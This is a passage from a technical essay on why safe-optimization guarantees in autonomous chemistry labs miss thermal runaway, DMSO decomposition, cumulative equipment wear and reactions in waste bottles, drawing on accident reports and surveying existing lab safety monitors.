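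The 12 earlier runs would have made this recipe an obvious choice for an initial safe set. But the software's variables probably would not have included the vessel's position in the oven. The recorded conditions would have looked the same in the thirteenth run as in the first twelve, although the liquid at the bottom was hotter.

### Thermal runaway

A reaction that gives off heat can make the liquid in a vial much hotter than the block that holds it. As the liquid warms, the reaction rate rises roughly exponentially, but heat escapes only in proportion to the temperature difference between the liquid and the block. If the block is cool enough, the liquid warms until it loses heat as fast as the reaction produces it. Above a certain block temperature, heat loss never catches up, and the reaction enters thermal runaway, in which the liquid keeps heating until the reactants run out or the vessel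 fails.

The reaction from the earlier safety example shows how abruptly it can start. At a block temperature of 60 °C the liquid was 4 K hotter than the block, and the limit was 15 K. Suppose now that the reaction's heat output doubles for every 10 degrees that the liquid warms. If *B* is the block temperature and *x* is the steady temperature rise, the heat balance is

*x* = 3.03 K × 2^((*B* + *x* − 60)/10),

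with both temperatures in degrees. The factor of 3.03 K makes *x* equal to 4 K at 60 °C. The equation ignores the gradual consumption of the reactants, which would delay a real runaway or sometimes prevent it.

| Block temperature | Steady rise of the liquid above the block |
|---|---|
| 50 °C | 1.7 K |
| 60 °C | 4.0 K |
| 65 °C | 6.9 K |
| 68 °C | 13.0 K |
| 69 °C | None: the liquid keeps heating |

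The threshold is just above 68 °C. A cautious chemist raising the temperature in 5 °C steps would see a rise of 4 K at 60 °C and 6.9 K at 65 °C, less than half the 15 K limit, and then lose the vial at 70 °C. The largest steady rise the equation allows is 14.4 K, so no stable run can exceed the limit, and the first violation the probe could record would be a runaway.

Real reactors behave similarly. In *Thermal Runaway of Chemical Reactors*, Misicko, Herrero and colleagues (2026) passed methanol vapour and oxygen over a platinum–bismuth catalyst to make formaldehyde, and measured temperatures along the tube. With the feed at 398 K (125 °C), there was only a minor hot spot. At 403 K, the temperature peaked near 500 K. In their model, the peak temperature barely responded to the feed temperature until about 403.4 K, where its sensitivity rose sharply. The reactor was also stable with up to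 4% oxygen but went into thermal runaway at 5%.

The heat came largely from the burning of methanol to carbon dioxide, a reaction that had hardly mattered at lower temperatures. It gives off much more heat than the reaction that makes formaldehyde, and it speeds up more sharply as the temperature rises. The threshold also depended on the catalyst. At 3% oxygen, the best catalyst stayed fairly stable, but two versions with less bismuth or none ran away. A search that can swap catalysts may therefore cross the threshold without changing the temperature.

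In a sealed vessel, the extra heat raises the pressure. The University of Akron's *Ampoule Explosion* (2017) describes a researcher who sealed about 8 ml of two reactive liquids under nitrogen in a 40 ml glass ampoule and began heating it in a fume hood. Within five minutes the polymerization ran away and the ampoule exploded, cracking the hood's front window in several places. The window was closed, and the researcher was unhurt.

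The university blames the expanding nitrogen. That explanation seems incomplete, because nitrogen sealed in at room temperature would reach only about 2 bar even at 300 °C. Vapour or decomposition gas from the overheated liquid probably contributed, unless the glass was already weak. Nobody measured the pressure, so the cause cannot be determined from the accident alone.

### A solvent with a delay

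Whether dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO), a common laboratory solvent, undergoes runaway decomposition depends on how long it is heated as well as on the temperature. The decomposition is autocatalytic, meaning its products speed it up. Deguchi (2021), in *Study on autocatalytic decomposition of dimethyl sulfoxide and safe handling system thereof*, held pure DMSO in closed metal cells under inert gas. At 160 °C and 170 °C, he saw no burst of heat in 10,000 minutes, nearly a week. At 185 °C, he saw none for about six days, and then the decomposition ran away.

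During the quiet period, acids slowly build up in the liquid. In further tests at 185 °C, this period lasted about eight days for pure DMSO but under two days with 0.2% formic acid or with air in the cell. Neither the added acid nor the air had much effect on the speed of the main decomposition once it started. The decomposition releases at least 550 joules per gram, enough to heat the liquid by nearly 300 °C if no heat escaped.

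Few robots heat a vial to 185 °C for a week, and Deguchi describes pure DMSO as stable below 150 °C. Reaction mixtures are more worrying. *Potential Explosion Hazards Associated with the Autocatalytic Thermal Decomposition of Dimethyl Sulfoxide* (Yang, Sheng and colleagues, 2020) lists acids, bases, halides, metals, oxidants and reductants among the substances that make the decomposition worse. These are ordinary ingredients in a reaction search. In *Potential Explosion Hazards with Using DMSO and DMF in Chemical Reactions* (2020), Yang reports measurements for DMSO mixed with sodium hydride, a strong base. Between 39 °C and 120 °C, gas from the mixture raised the pressure in a closed cell from 129 to 1,289 psi (about 9 to 89 bar).

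The measured decomposition threshold also depends on the test method. Yang and colleagues report that pure DMSO starts to decompose at about 278 °C in differential scanning calorimetry, which typically heats a tiny sample quickly, but at around 189 °C in accelerating rate calorimetry, which can use a larger sample and allow time for it to heat itself. A laboratory that based its temperature limit on the faster test could set it almost 90 °C too high.

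Accidents with DMSO do happen at the scale of a single vessel. Toreki (2008), in *Pressure tube for organic synthesis*, recalls a small sealed glass vessel of DMSO that exploded in the middle of the night. It was behind a shield in a closed fume hood, and the explosion damaged only a stirring plate. In an email thread on *Hydrothermal and solvothermal reactor safety* (2019), the safety specialist Daniel Kuespert describes a steel vessel whose pressure-relief disc burst while it was being heated unattended overnight. Kuespert suspected the DMSO, but the head of the laboratory disagreed. The other possible cause was a plastic in the mixture.

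### What a threshold does to the safety theorem

Even if the laboratory fitted a gauge to every vial and listed the pressure margin as a constraint, the theorem would cover pressure only if that margin changed smoothly enough with the conditions.

Solvent vapour is manageable because its pressure rises steeply but predictably, and the software could instead model the logarithm of the pressure, which changes much more gently. A runaway reaction is harder to handle because, in the heat-balance example, the slope increases without bound near 68 °C, so no finite limit on it is correct. Using the earlier limit of 0.5 K per degree, the software certified temperatures up to 76 °C, well past the threshold.

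In a real vial the reactants eventually run out, so the slope stays finite, but it may still be too steep to use. In the methanol reactor, raising the feed temperature by 5 K raised the peak temperature by about 90 K, a slope of about 18 K per degree. With that slope as the limit, a guaranteed margin of 8 K would certify a step of less than half a degree. The search would be safe from this hazard but would make very little progress.

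Dropping the slope limit and relying on the Gaussian process does not solve the problem. Data from below the threshold suggest a gentle curve, and a model with a long length scale will extend that curve past 68 °C with narrow confidence intervals. Correcting the model would require data from above the threshold, and collecting them could destroy the vial.

DMSO also violates the assumption that a constraint is a fixed function of the conditions. Two vials held at the same temperature for the same time can behave differently if one contains fresh solvent and the other previously heated solvent. Time could be one of the variables, but the software would also need a record of the solvent's history.

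A live gauge could still be useful, because the robot could switch off the heater when the pressure starts to climb. This works well when the pressure comes from vapour, which depends on the heater. It may not stop a runaway reaction, because the liquid makes its own heat and the block cools slowly. At Akron, the whole sequence took less than five minutes.

### Flow reactors

A flow reactor pumps the reagents through a narrow heated tube instead of sealing them in vials. A pressure regulator at the outlet keeps the solvent from boiling. Only a little liquid is hot at any moment, and the narrow tube loses heat quickly, which makes a runaway reaction less likely. Every experiment passes through the same tube, so one or two sensors can monitor the whole campaign, and the software can stop the pumps if the pressure exceeds a limit.

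Sealed vials have no shared point where one gauge could measure the pressure in all of them. *Design and Validation of a High-Throughput Reductive Catalytic Fractionation Method* describes stackable metal plates with 24 small wells each, built for reactions in hot solvent at pressures that can exceed 80 bar. The paper notes that each well is a closed system with its own headspace, so a gauge on one well would not measure the pressure in the next. *Kinetics Control of Mithrene Formation in a High-Pressure Inert Environment* instead describes a single steel chamber with a calibrated gauge, and reports that glass vials had occasionally fractured above 170 °C.

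Flow is therefore the better design for controlling pressure, at least for reactions that don't form solids that clog the tube. But a pressure sensor at the pump shows only that the tube is blocked, not where. If the software responds by stopping the pumps, the liquid in the heated section stays there longer than planned. If that section has a blockage at one end and a one-way valve at the other, it becomes a small sealed vessel.

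A pressure sensor can also miss a hot spot. The methanol reactor was a flow reactor running at atmospheric pressure with an open outlet, so the gas could expand and leave. Misicko and colleagues found the runaway because they had put thermocouples inside the tube. *Temperature measurements with two different IR sensors* explains that the electromagnetic field in a microwave-heated tube disturbs ordinary thermocouples, so they do not work there.

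Beyond the regulator, the liquid runs into a collection bottle at normal pressure, where dissolved gas comes out and any slow reaction continues. If somebody caps the bottle, pressure can build up again even without a heater, and there is no sensor to detect it. UC Irvine's *Glass Container Incident* (2023) describes a researcher who took a 100 ml glass container out of a freezer and left it unattended on the bench. The container shattered as its contents warmed towards room temperature.

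## Corrosion and mixed waste

The robot discards each vial after its run, along with any strained cap or scratched glass. The needle that fills the vials, the valves and tubing behind it, and the waste bottle stay in use, so the effects of one experiment can carry over into the next. A constraint function *g*(*a*) doesn't capture these effects because it depends only on the conditions *a* of a single run. For the same conditions, its value is the same in the first run of a campaign as in the five-hundredth.

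### A limit that every run meets

Suppose each run dissolves 0.5 µm from the inner wall of a steel needle, which is likely to leak once it has lost 100 µm (the figures are invented). The laboratory lists corrosion as a constraint and allows at most 1 µm per run, so every run passes. After 200 runs the needle has lost 200 × 0.5 µm = 100 µm, and it may leak during run 201 even though that run is no more corrosive than the first.

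The safety theorem is still true at that point, because it covers *g*(*aₙ*) ≥ 0 for each trial *n* separately. The needle needs a limit on a sum:

*w*(*a*₁) + *w*(*a*₂) + … + *w*(*aₙ*) ≤ *W*,

where *w*(*a*) is the metal lost in a run under conditions *a* and *W* is the total allowance.

A laboratory that knows how many runs a campaign will include can enforce a total corrosion allowance by setting a stricter limit on each run. For an allowance of 100 µm over 1,000 runs, the limit would be 0.1 µm per run. But that would ban a recipe that causes 0.5 µm of corrosion per run, even if the search required only ten runs of it, which would use 5% of the allowance.

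In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) prove that a rule without memory can miss the best plan when total damage is capped. In their counterexample, a machine can go left, which earns a reward and causes one unit of damage, or right, which ends the episode. If the cap is 10 units, the best plan is to go left ten times and then right. A rule without memory has to treat every step alike, so it can be certain of respecting the cap only if it goes right immediately, which earns the least reward. They also prove that the only memory a rule needs is one extra number, the remaining damage budget.

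Dividing the allowance by the loss per run can also overestimate the needle's life, because a rough or pitted surface may corrode faster than a smooth one. If the first run removed 0.5 µm of metal and each later run removed 1% more than the one before, the needle would reach its limit in run 111.

### What corrodes, and how it fails

A thin layer of chromium oxide protects stainless steel. Acid can dissolve this layer, and chloride can break through it in small spots, where corrosion forms pits. Waters' *Material limitations for strong acids and bases* warns that certain acids attack stainless steel below pH 2.3, especially when halogens are present. Some solvents can also produce acid. Agilent advises against using chloroform in steel equipment because chloroform can react with oxygen to form hydrochloric acid.

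Equipment can also corrode between experiments, and the software does not choose how long it sits idle. Agilent notes that non-volatile acids become more concentrated as the liquid around them evaporates, so a solution that is harmless during a run may corrode a valve overnight. In the manual for one of its steel pumps, Waters permits almost any liquid but warns that halide salts, such as chlorides, will pit the steel if they are left in the pump for a long time.

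Corrosion rates vary widely. ThalesNano's *H-Cube Advance/Pro Solvent Resistance* (2025), a guide for a flow reactor, gives a rate equivalent to about 1.8 µm a year for trifluoroacetic acid on a common stainless steel at 71 °C. At that rate, the needle's 0.1 mm allowance would last about 56 years. This is reassuring for that acid, but such rates usually come from the weight a sample loses, averaged over its surface, and a single pit can go much deeper than the average.

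Fluoride attacks glass, particularly in acid, by turning the silica into compounds that dissolve or evaporate. A disposable vial may lose too little glass in one run to matter, but the quartz window in a chromatograph's detector stays in place for the whole campaign. If the window clouds over, small by-product peaks become even harder to see.

Solvents swell or crack plastics and rubber. Thermo Fisher's *HPLC instrument introduction* lists tetrahydrofuran, chloroform, ketones and DMSO among the liquids that can shorten the life of pump seals. Welch's *Maintenance of HPLC Systems* reports tests in which acetone cracked PEEK, a plastic often used for tubing, after 20 minutes. Other materials have different problem solvents. Titanium resists many chemicals that corrode steel, but Thermo Fisher warns that dry methanol can make it crack under stress, particularly with formic acid present, and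 recommends adding at least 3% water. If a search can choose any solvent, there may be no tubing that suits them all.

A damaged seal or tube can leak flammable or toxic liquid onto a hot block. Corrosion particles and fragments of seal can block a valve, which a pressure sensor on the pump may detect. Damage can also distort the results without stopping the run. For instance, iron or nickel from corroding steel may catalyse a reaction, and the software would attribute the extra yield to the conditions it had chosen. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes a checking system for liquid-handling robots, warns that silent failures corrupt the data, and that the errors compound as the model updates and proposes new experiments.

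Corrupted data can also undermine a listed safety constraint. Suppose a worn seal makes the pump deliver 10% too little of a reagent. The vials stay cooler than they would with the full dose, so the software records a large temperature margin and certifies hotter conditions. A technician then replaces the seal, and the next vial gets the full dose under conditions that were safe only for the smaller one.

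### A disc that broke in normal use

Researchers at the University of California, Davis, routinely used a small autoclave for reactions with hydrogen under pressure. During one experiment, the vessel expelled its contents with a loud bang. According to UC Davis' *Lessons Learned*, metal fatigue had broken the vessel's pressure disc under normal operating conditions. Fatigue is the growth of small cracks as a load repeatedly rises and falls. A blast shield the researchers had set up inside a fume hood confined the contents to the back of the hood.

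Even a perfect pressure gauge would have given no warning, because the pressure was normal and the disc had weakened. An optimizer whose constraint was the vessel's rating minus the measured pressure would have recorded an ample margin in that run, as in all the earlier ones.

Engineers often estimate fatigue with Miner's rule. If a part would survive *N* cycles at a given load, each cycle at that load uses up 1/*N* of its life. For example, a disc might last 1,000 cycles at 40 bar or 200 at 60 bar. After 500 cycles at 40 bar and 100 at 60 bar, it would have used half its life at each pressure and be due to fail. The rule is approximate, partly because it ignores the order of the loads. UC Davis recommends scheduled inspection and maintenance, which can catch a crack that the calculation did not predict.

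### What collects in the waste bottle

In the laboratory with the capped vials, the robot empties each finished vial into a shared waste bottle. A constraint on the reaction covers what happens in the vial, but the effluent may also react with waste from an earlier run. With *n* different effluents, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs might react. Forty effluents make 780 pairs, and 200 make 19,900. Run 200 alone adds 199 new pairs, even if its chemistry is ordinary. Two hundred effluents also make more than 1.3 million possible mixtures of three, and any of these mixtures may react only after a delay.

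The number of possible pairs overstates the danger of a narrow search. If the software varies only temperature and time, all 200 effluents contain much the same chemicals, and most pairs are harmless. The number is a better guide to the danger when the software can change solvents, acids and oxidants, or when several projects share a waste bottle. Chemists avoid checking every pair by sorting waste into classes, such as acids, oxidizers and organic solvents, and keeping incompatible classes apart. Ten classes make only 45 pairs, which a compatibility database can screen, but sorting requires knowing what each effluent contains.

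Three kinds of mixture cause much of the trouble:

- Nitric acid and other oxidizing acids react with organic solvents such as ethanol and acetone, giving off heat and gas.
- Acids release hydrogen cyanide from cyanide salts and hydrogen sulfide, another highly toxic gas, from sulfides.
- Some waste gives off gas slowly by itself, which is harmless in a vented bottle but can burst a capped one.

The University of Toledo's *Nitric Acid Disposal Alert* identifies nitric acid waste as the most common cause of the waste-bottle explosions its safety office has encountered. A bottle of hydrochloric acid, nitric acid and acetone exploded there in September 2024, and people in the offices upstairs felt the blast. The university warns that mixtures of nitric acid and organic chemicals may take minutes, hours or days to react violently.

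### Explosions after the experiment

On 14 October 2011, a bottle of nitric acid waste exploded in a fume hood at Texas Tech University and threw glass as far as 56 feet (17 metres). Two chemists from a private company had been using the laboratory for a reaction they had run there twice before. At about 4:30 that afternoon, an hour or so before the explosion, they left a product to crystallize and went out. Martin, in *Incident Report Chemistry 332*, concludes that the process in the hood at the time was not involved. No one had added waste to the bottle for two days.

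A consultant found that nitric acid had most likely reacted with ethanol in the tightly capped bottle and generated gas. Either somebody had poured solvent into the acid waste by mistake, or the bottle, which had originally held hexane, had not been empty to begin with. The university had inspected the room a month earlier and found no deficiencies.

No constraint on the reaction could have prevented this, since the reaction was proceeding normally. The delay would also mislead an optimizer that used the accident as data, because it would record the explosion during the crystallization on 14 October, although the cause dated from 12 October or earlier.

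A similar accident injured four people at the same university in 2015. Texas Tech University's *Failure to Segregate Waste Streams Mixes Nitric Acid and Organic Solvent* describes a preparation session for teaching assistants on 30 January. The course had dropped a nitric acid wash in 2011, but the written instructions still included it. The used acid went into a bottle containing methanol, and somebody capped the bottle for the weekend. It exploded on 2 February as a student tried to open it. In response, the university supplied pressure-relief caps for this type of waste. The consultant had noted in 2011 that venting caps would have reduced the pressure.

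Delays can be much shorter. The University of Victoria's *Acid Waste Container Explosion* describes a researcher who poured 500 ml of nitric acid into a shared container of acidic waste. The container exploded 15 to 20 minutes later and lodged in the ceiling. UC Santa Barbara's *Nitric Acid Waste Bottle Reaction* describes a student who added a mixture of nitric acid and ethanol to a waste bottle, which began to foam and give off brown gas within 30 seconds. The student had not recapped the bottle, and nobody was hurt. A robot that checked the waste container a minute after each addition might have caught the Santa Barbara reaction, but not the Victoria one.

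Knowing what is in a waste bottle does not always prevent an accident. UCLA's *Chemical Waste Bottle Exploded in Lab* describes a bottle that was correctly labeled as a mixture of nitric, sulfuric and hydrochloric acids but had no warning that such mixtures give off gas as they decompose, even without contamination. The bottle exploded while the laboratory was empty.

An automated instrument can create an incompatible mixture by itself. CDC's *Important Update about Molecular Transport Media (MTM) and Cyanide Gas* (June 2020) warned about a liquid used to preserve samples for coronavirus tests. One widely used testing machine disinfects with bleach, which reacts with an ingredient of that liquid to release cyanide gas. States had labelled the boxes but not the individual vials. FDA's *Transport Media Safety Risk* mentions reports of the reaction in laboratories, but no injuries. MedTech Dive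 reported that the machine's manual carried a prominent warning, but some laboratories had used the liquid anyway. A self-driving laboratory that checks each reaction but not its cleaning fluids could create the same hazard.

### Adding history to the optimizer

An optimizer can account for these hazards if it has a record of what earlier runs have done. The simplest record is a campaign budget. The laboratory allows the needle 100 µm of wear, subtracts a cautious estimate of the wear after each run, and replaces the needle before the budget runs out. After 150 runs at 0.5 µm, 25 µm remain, enough for 50 more such runs or 250 runs of a recipe that causes 0.1 µm of wear. This differs from the "failure budgets" that Stenger and colleagues describe, which cap the number of runs that violate a constraint, because no run in the needle example violates one.

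The budget is reliable only if the estimate for each run is accurate. A manufacturer's corrosion table may cover an acid and a salt separately but not the mixture that the software has just proposed. The count also has to be kept for each needle rather than each campaign, since two campaigns of 150 runs could each stay within the limit of 200 and together wear the needle out. A wear count needs at least as much protection as the count of equipment faults in the self-driving laboratory that *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes. If the same fault occurs twice in a row, that system stops and waits for a person, and it stores the count permanently so that restarting the server cannot erase it.

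More elaborate methods include the remaining budget in the state the software uses to plan its next action. Castellano and colleagues calculate, for each action, the smallest budget that leaves a safe way to continue. If a run uses 0.5 µm and flushing out the acid afterwards uses another 0.2 µm, the robot should not start with only 0.6 µm left. *Sauté RL* (2022) also tracks the remaining budget, so the software can learn to act more carefully as the budget shrinks. The method in *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) extends to several budgets, which would suit a laboratory with both a corroding needle and a fatigued disc.

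These methods come from reinforcement learning and require information about how much damage each action does. Castellano and colleagues assume a signal after every step that shows whether damage occurred, but a slowly swelling seal gives no such signal. Planning can also be difficult. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) cites proofs that some problems with limits that must hold at every step are computationally hard.

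Safe Bayesian optimization can instead treat wear as a context, a variable that affects the result but that the software does not choose. Berkenkamp and colleagues give a robot's battery level as an example. Their kernel multiplies the similarity of two sets of conditions by the similarity of their contexts, so a result from a new needle has little influence on predictions for a badly worn one. They extend the safety theorem to contexts that arrive in any order, provided every context has at least one set of conditions known to be safe. If a context has none, the software must stop and ask an expert.

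This would work if the laboratory could measure the wear and include it in a constraint such as the needle's remaining strength. But the method treats wear as an outside condition that its experiments don't affect. It finds a run that is safe for the needle today and ignores how much wear that run will add, so it may use up all the allowable wear on unimportant experiments. Contexts also help the search most when they recur, as battery levels do. But a needle never returns to an earlier state of wear unless somebody replaces it, and a waste bottle may never have the same contents twice.

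Elapsed time is easier to record than wear, but it is a poor substitute in chemistry because a week of running hydrochloric acid can corrode equipment more than a week of running toluene. The algorithm in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* relies on elapsed time and needs a limit on how fast each constraint can change. It subtracts that much from the safety margin at every step and stops if no safe condition remains. In a gas-compressor simulation, it certified 74% fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt, but it covered 40% less of the truly safe region, and its total shortfall in performance was 75% larger.

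Fébba, Callahan and colleagues (2026) used this approach in a real laboratory on a device that degrades. In *Autonomous Reliability Qualification of Ga2O3-based diode sensors via Safe Active Learning*, they exposed a sensor to hydrogen at 350 to 550 °C and let the software choose the conditions. A healthy diode passes far more current in one direction than in the other, so they required the ratio of the two currents to stay above a minimum. Their Gaussian process predicted this ratio from the temperature, the hydrogen concentration and the elapsed time. If no condition looked safe, the software repeated the most recent safe one to find out whether the device or the model was at fault.

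In the cautious first phase, only one measurement fell below the minimum, and it came from an unusually erratic batch of readings. In the second phase, Fébba and colleagues deliberately lowered the minimum to study the damage. The result is encouraging, but the software could measure the device's condition directly in every run, which is not the case for a corroding valve. They limit their claim to devices for which such a measurement exists.

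Waste is harder to handle than wear because the danger depends on which chemicals are mixed, as well as how much there is. A litre of nitric acid and a litre of ethanol may be safe in separate bottles, but they must not be mixed, and a limit on total volume cannot express that rule. The state has to list the contents of each bottle, and the software has to check every addition against that list. Tracking 30 chemicals would take 30 numbers per bottle, which is far too many for SafeOpt's grid, although a table of forbidden combinations could use them.

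Such a list is wrong if a reaction forms a by-product that nobody has identified, if a visitor empties a beaker into the bottle, or if the bottle still holds some of its original solvent, as may have happened at Texas Tech in 2011. Martin recommends cleaning bottles before they hold waste and disposing of them within a month or when they are three-quarters full, whichever comes first. Starting again with a clean, empty bottle makes the list match the contents.

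### The incentive to skip cleaning

Rewarding a laboratory for speed can increase wear on its equipment. Suppose a run takes 20 minutes and washing the needle and tubing takes another 5. The robot completes about 58 runs a day with washing and 72 without, a gain of 25%. If the software controls washing, the reward strongly favors skipping it, because the time saved shows up immediately while the acid left in the valves may take months to cause a leak.

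Poor cleaning may also affect the measured yields, but not always in a way that discourages it. If 2% of a sample with an 80% yield stays in the needle, it can add up to 1.6 points to the next result, making a poor recipe that follows a good one look better than it is. A blank sample between runs would reveal the carry-over, but it also takes time.

*Automating Care by Self-maintainability for Full Laboratory Automation* (2025) argues that an automated laboratory should recognize when it needs upkeep and carry it out itself. A safe first step is to make washing a fixed part of every run, so that the optimizer cannot skip it to save time. Once the software has a good model of wear, it could compare the time a wash takes with the damage it prevents, but until then it can account only for the time.

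However, a wash that protects the needle can put the most dangerous ingredient into the waste bottle. The nitric acid in the Victoria accident came from a bath for cleaning equipment, and laboratories clean glassware with acid mixtures like the one in the UCLA bottle.

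## What autonomous laboratories measure and what they leave to people

A pitted valve or a warm waste bottle may show signs of trouble before it fails, but an instrument or a person has to detect them. Most instruments in an autonomous laboratory measure the product. A few research groups have built separate safety monitors, which mainly check for spills, collisions, fires and missing lab coats.

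Papers on autonomous laboratories seldom list every sensor. A laboratory may have a pressure gauge that its paper does not mention, so it is fairer to describe pressure as "not reported" than as "not measured". The second description is a stronger claim and fits a system whose sensors could not detect the hazard. For example, a camera pointed at a rigid vial cannot detect the pressure rising inside it.

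### Four working platforms

Pilon, Savino and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible and affordable self-driving laboratory for automated reaction optimization*, describe RoboChem-Flex, a low-cost platform that pumps small slugs of reaction mixture through a heated or illuminated tube. Each run uses only 5 to 50 micromoles of material. The platform measures the product with an NMR spectrometer, a liquid chromatograph or a Raman instrument, which identifies molecules from the light they scatter. Sensors on the pumps track the plungers and help prevent blockages. The reagent vials have septum caps, and an inert-gas line compensates for pressure changes inside them. The line probably makes the vials safer than fully sealed ones, although the article presents it mainly as a way to keep samples from degrading. The article does not mention sensors for leaks, corrosion or reactions in the waste.

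In one of their experiments, an enzyme reaction made two similar alcohols, and the software first looked for conditions that favoured the desired one. The team then set it to favour the other, and within three rounds it found conditions that made considerably more of this by-product. Nothing suggests that the by-product was dangerous, but the same equipment and ingredients could evidently produce very different amounts of it. The software worked from raw peak sizes, without a pure sample of either alcohol for comparison, so a laboratory could track an unidentified peak in the same way. Pilon and colleagues remark that academic laboratories often skip impurity tracking for lack of time.

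The language-model agent in *La Agente Óptima* ran a five-day campaign on RoboChem-Flex. A separate program between the agent and the robot accepted one campaign at a time, rejected conditions that the equipment could not deliver, and required a technician on site to certify the layout of the vials before chemistry began. The software therefore relied on a person to know what was in each vial. The team also configured the agent's supervising program to halt the campaign after five consecutive results with no yield or no product peak. Such a run suggests a broken instrument, but a dangerous reaction with a good yield would not trigger the rule.

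The first experiment in this campaign gave a yield of zero. When the operator asked why, the agent opened the raw NMR record and found a large signal far from where the product should appear, possibly from a compound derived from one of the reagents. The optimizer had received only the yield value, not the NMR record.

In another campaign, on a platform that photographs droplets, the backlight moved slightly and the image software could no longer find the outline of some drops. The campaign program recorded each failed measurement as the worst possible result, which steered the search away from a promising region. The experimentalist found the fault but did not tell the agent. The agent later recognized that the program should have treated those results as missing. Leaving out a failed reading is the right correction for a yield, but it could be dangerous for a safety constraint, because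 the instrument might have failed for the same reason that the run was unsafe.

In *Navigating the path to autonomy*, Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues (2026) at Argonne National Laboratory measured how long reactive battery chemicals survive in different solvents. A robot filled plastic plates with up to 384 small wells, and two plate readers inside a nitrogen-filled glovebox recorded how much light each well absorbed. The setup could handle 768 samples a week. The article does not report what monitored the glovebox atmosphere or what would have stopped a run.

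The Argonne team first tested by hand whether the plates could withstand the solvents. One solvent dissolved its polystyrene well, turning it black almost immediately, and a very common battery solvent did the same within ten days. Later, a misaligned robot picked up an entire plate while trying to draw liquid. Robertson and colleagues cite the episode as a reminder that safety checks are needed. They also say that few, if any, autonomous laboratories have adequately automated jobs such as cleaning and waste disposal.

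The fourth platform has the best reported coverage of pressure. Diazo compounds contain a pair of nitrogen atoms that can leave as gas, and some are explosive. Vargas, Schwarzer and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous optimization of continuous-flow diazo intermediates synthesis*, made three diazo compounds in a microfluidic reactor while Bayesian optimization varied conditions such as temperature, pressure and acid concentration. An infrared spectrometer tracked the reaction, and the system monitored temperature and pressure in real time and kept both within preset limits. The chemists already knew these compounds were unstable, so they had a reason to include this monitoring.

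### Tests of three safety monitors

*Chemist Eye* uses ordinary, depth-sensing and infrared cameras together with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It checks for people without lab coats, people who may have collapsed, and hot spots. When it detects any of these, it can stop the mobile robots or send them elsewhere, play a spoken warning and message the staff. The article describes no link to the heaters, so the reaction would continue.

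The Liverpool team tested the system on recordings from a real laboratory, because starting fires or staging collapses near robots would have been unsafe. On a first set of 400 images, the better of two models was 97.5% accurate for lab coats and 97% for posture. Its accuracy fell to about 83% for lab coats and 90% for posture on a second set of 900 images, which showed up to three people, some of them partly hidden. It missed 23% of the cases in which someone had no lab coat, and it reported a collapse in 17% of the images that didn't show one.

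The models were worse at deciding where to send the robots. With only a map, they chose acceptable positions in two to six of ten trials, and some choices put a robot close to the simulated fire. When the researchers supplied a list of locations from which ordinary software had already removed the danger area, the better model in each test succeeded in nine or ten of ten trials. The researchers conclude that such models are not yet trustworthy for autonomous safety decisions and that Chemist Eye is not ready for full-scale use as a safety system. They see more promise in alerting people.

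In the tests, the infrared camera raised an alarm at 55 °C. The heating block that holds the capped vials runs at 60 °C or more, so that laboratory would need a higher alarm threshold. The camera also measures only the temperature of outer surfaces, and the hottest liquid may be inside a vial, surrounded by metal.

*PREVENT* gives a mobile robot cameras and a gas sensor. One image classifier learned what a normal scene looks like, such as a clean floor or a full rack of capped vials, and treats a clear departure from it as a hazard. A second model then identifies the problem. The gas sensor stops the robot when the concentration of organic vapour passes 2.5 ppm. That threshold is the average of readings from sealed vials of acetone, ethanol and isopropanol, so it marks an unusual amount of vapour rather than a toxic one. The sensor responds to organic vapours regardless of their toxicity.

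Used alone, each sensor made mistakes. The first classifier was right in 92% to 97% of trials, depending on the task, and most of its errors involved small transparent objects or an uncapped vial far from the camera. The gas sensor was right in 88% to 90%. Open or spilled isopropanol often gave readings below the threshold. The team then combined the sensors and tested the robot on three tasks, with ten hazardous and ten safe runs for each, and it made no errors. The checks lengthened safe runs by 8% in one task and by 57% in another. They would need more training before the robot could use them elsewhere.

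RABIT checks commands instead of images. Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (2024), gave it 11 general rules and four for their partner laboratory. One rule is that a robot arm must not enter a device whose door is closed. The program intercepts each command and stops the experiment if the command breaks a rule or if a device does not reach the expected state afterwards.

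To test RABIT, a colleague posed as an inexperienced programmer and made 16 harmful changes to the experiment scripts. The test used cheap educational robots, with toys and cardboard mockups as the other equipment. RABIT caught eight of the 16 errors at first, 12 after the team revised it, and 13 with help from a simulator. It caught all six that could have broken expensive equipment, and it raised no false alarms. Because the gripper had no sensor, RABIT missed cases in which the arm had failed to pick up a vial. The later scores are somewhat inflated, since the team had revised the program after seeing which errors it missed. Wattoo and colleagues warn against using the detection rate to predict performance in real laboratories.

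RABIT's rules cover the order of actions and the state of the equipment. One allows the robot to transfer a substance from a full container to an empty or partly filled one. Under that rule, the robot could pour nitric acid into a bottle half full of ethanol unless the laboratory added its own rule and a record of what each container held.

The table sets these systems against the four hazard channels.

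| System | What stops or holds a run | Toxic by-products | Pressure in vessels | Corrosion | Reactions in waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboChem-Flex | Pump position sensors | Only compounds included in the analysis | Gas line to vials; gauge not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| *La Agente Óptima* on RoboChem-Flex | Invalid requests; five failed results in a row | Visible in raw spectra if someone looks | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
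| Argonne glovebox | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Plates tested by hand beforehand | Left to people |
| Diazo reactor | Temperature and pressure limits | Some may show in the infrared spectrum | Measured | Not in the abstract | Not in the abstract |
| Chemist Eye | Missing lab coat, possible collapse or hot spot (robots only) | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
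| PREVENT | Spill, misplaced object or organic vapour (robot only) | Organic vapour outside the vial | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| RABIT | Invalid command or unexpected device state | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

A laboratory could install all three monitors and still not measure the pressure in its vials, the thickness of its needle or the contents of its waste bottle. Cameras and gas sensors might detect consequences such as broken glass or escaping solvent. That would help limit further harm, but it would be too late to prevent the first failure.

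More sensors also bring more false alarms. Wattoo and colleagues visited a second self-driving laboratory in Vancouver where staff had stopped using safety sensors because of the risk of frequent false alarms and malfunctions.

### What a person notices

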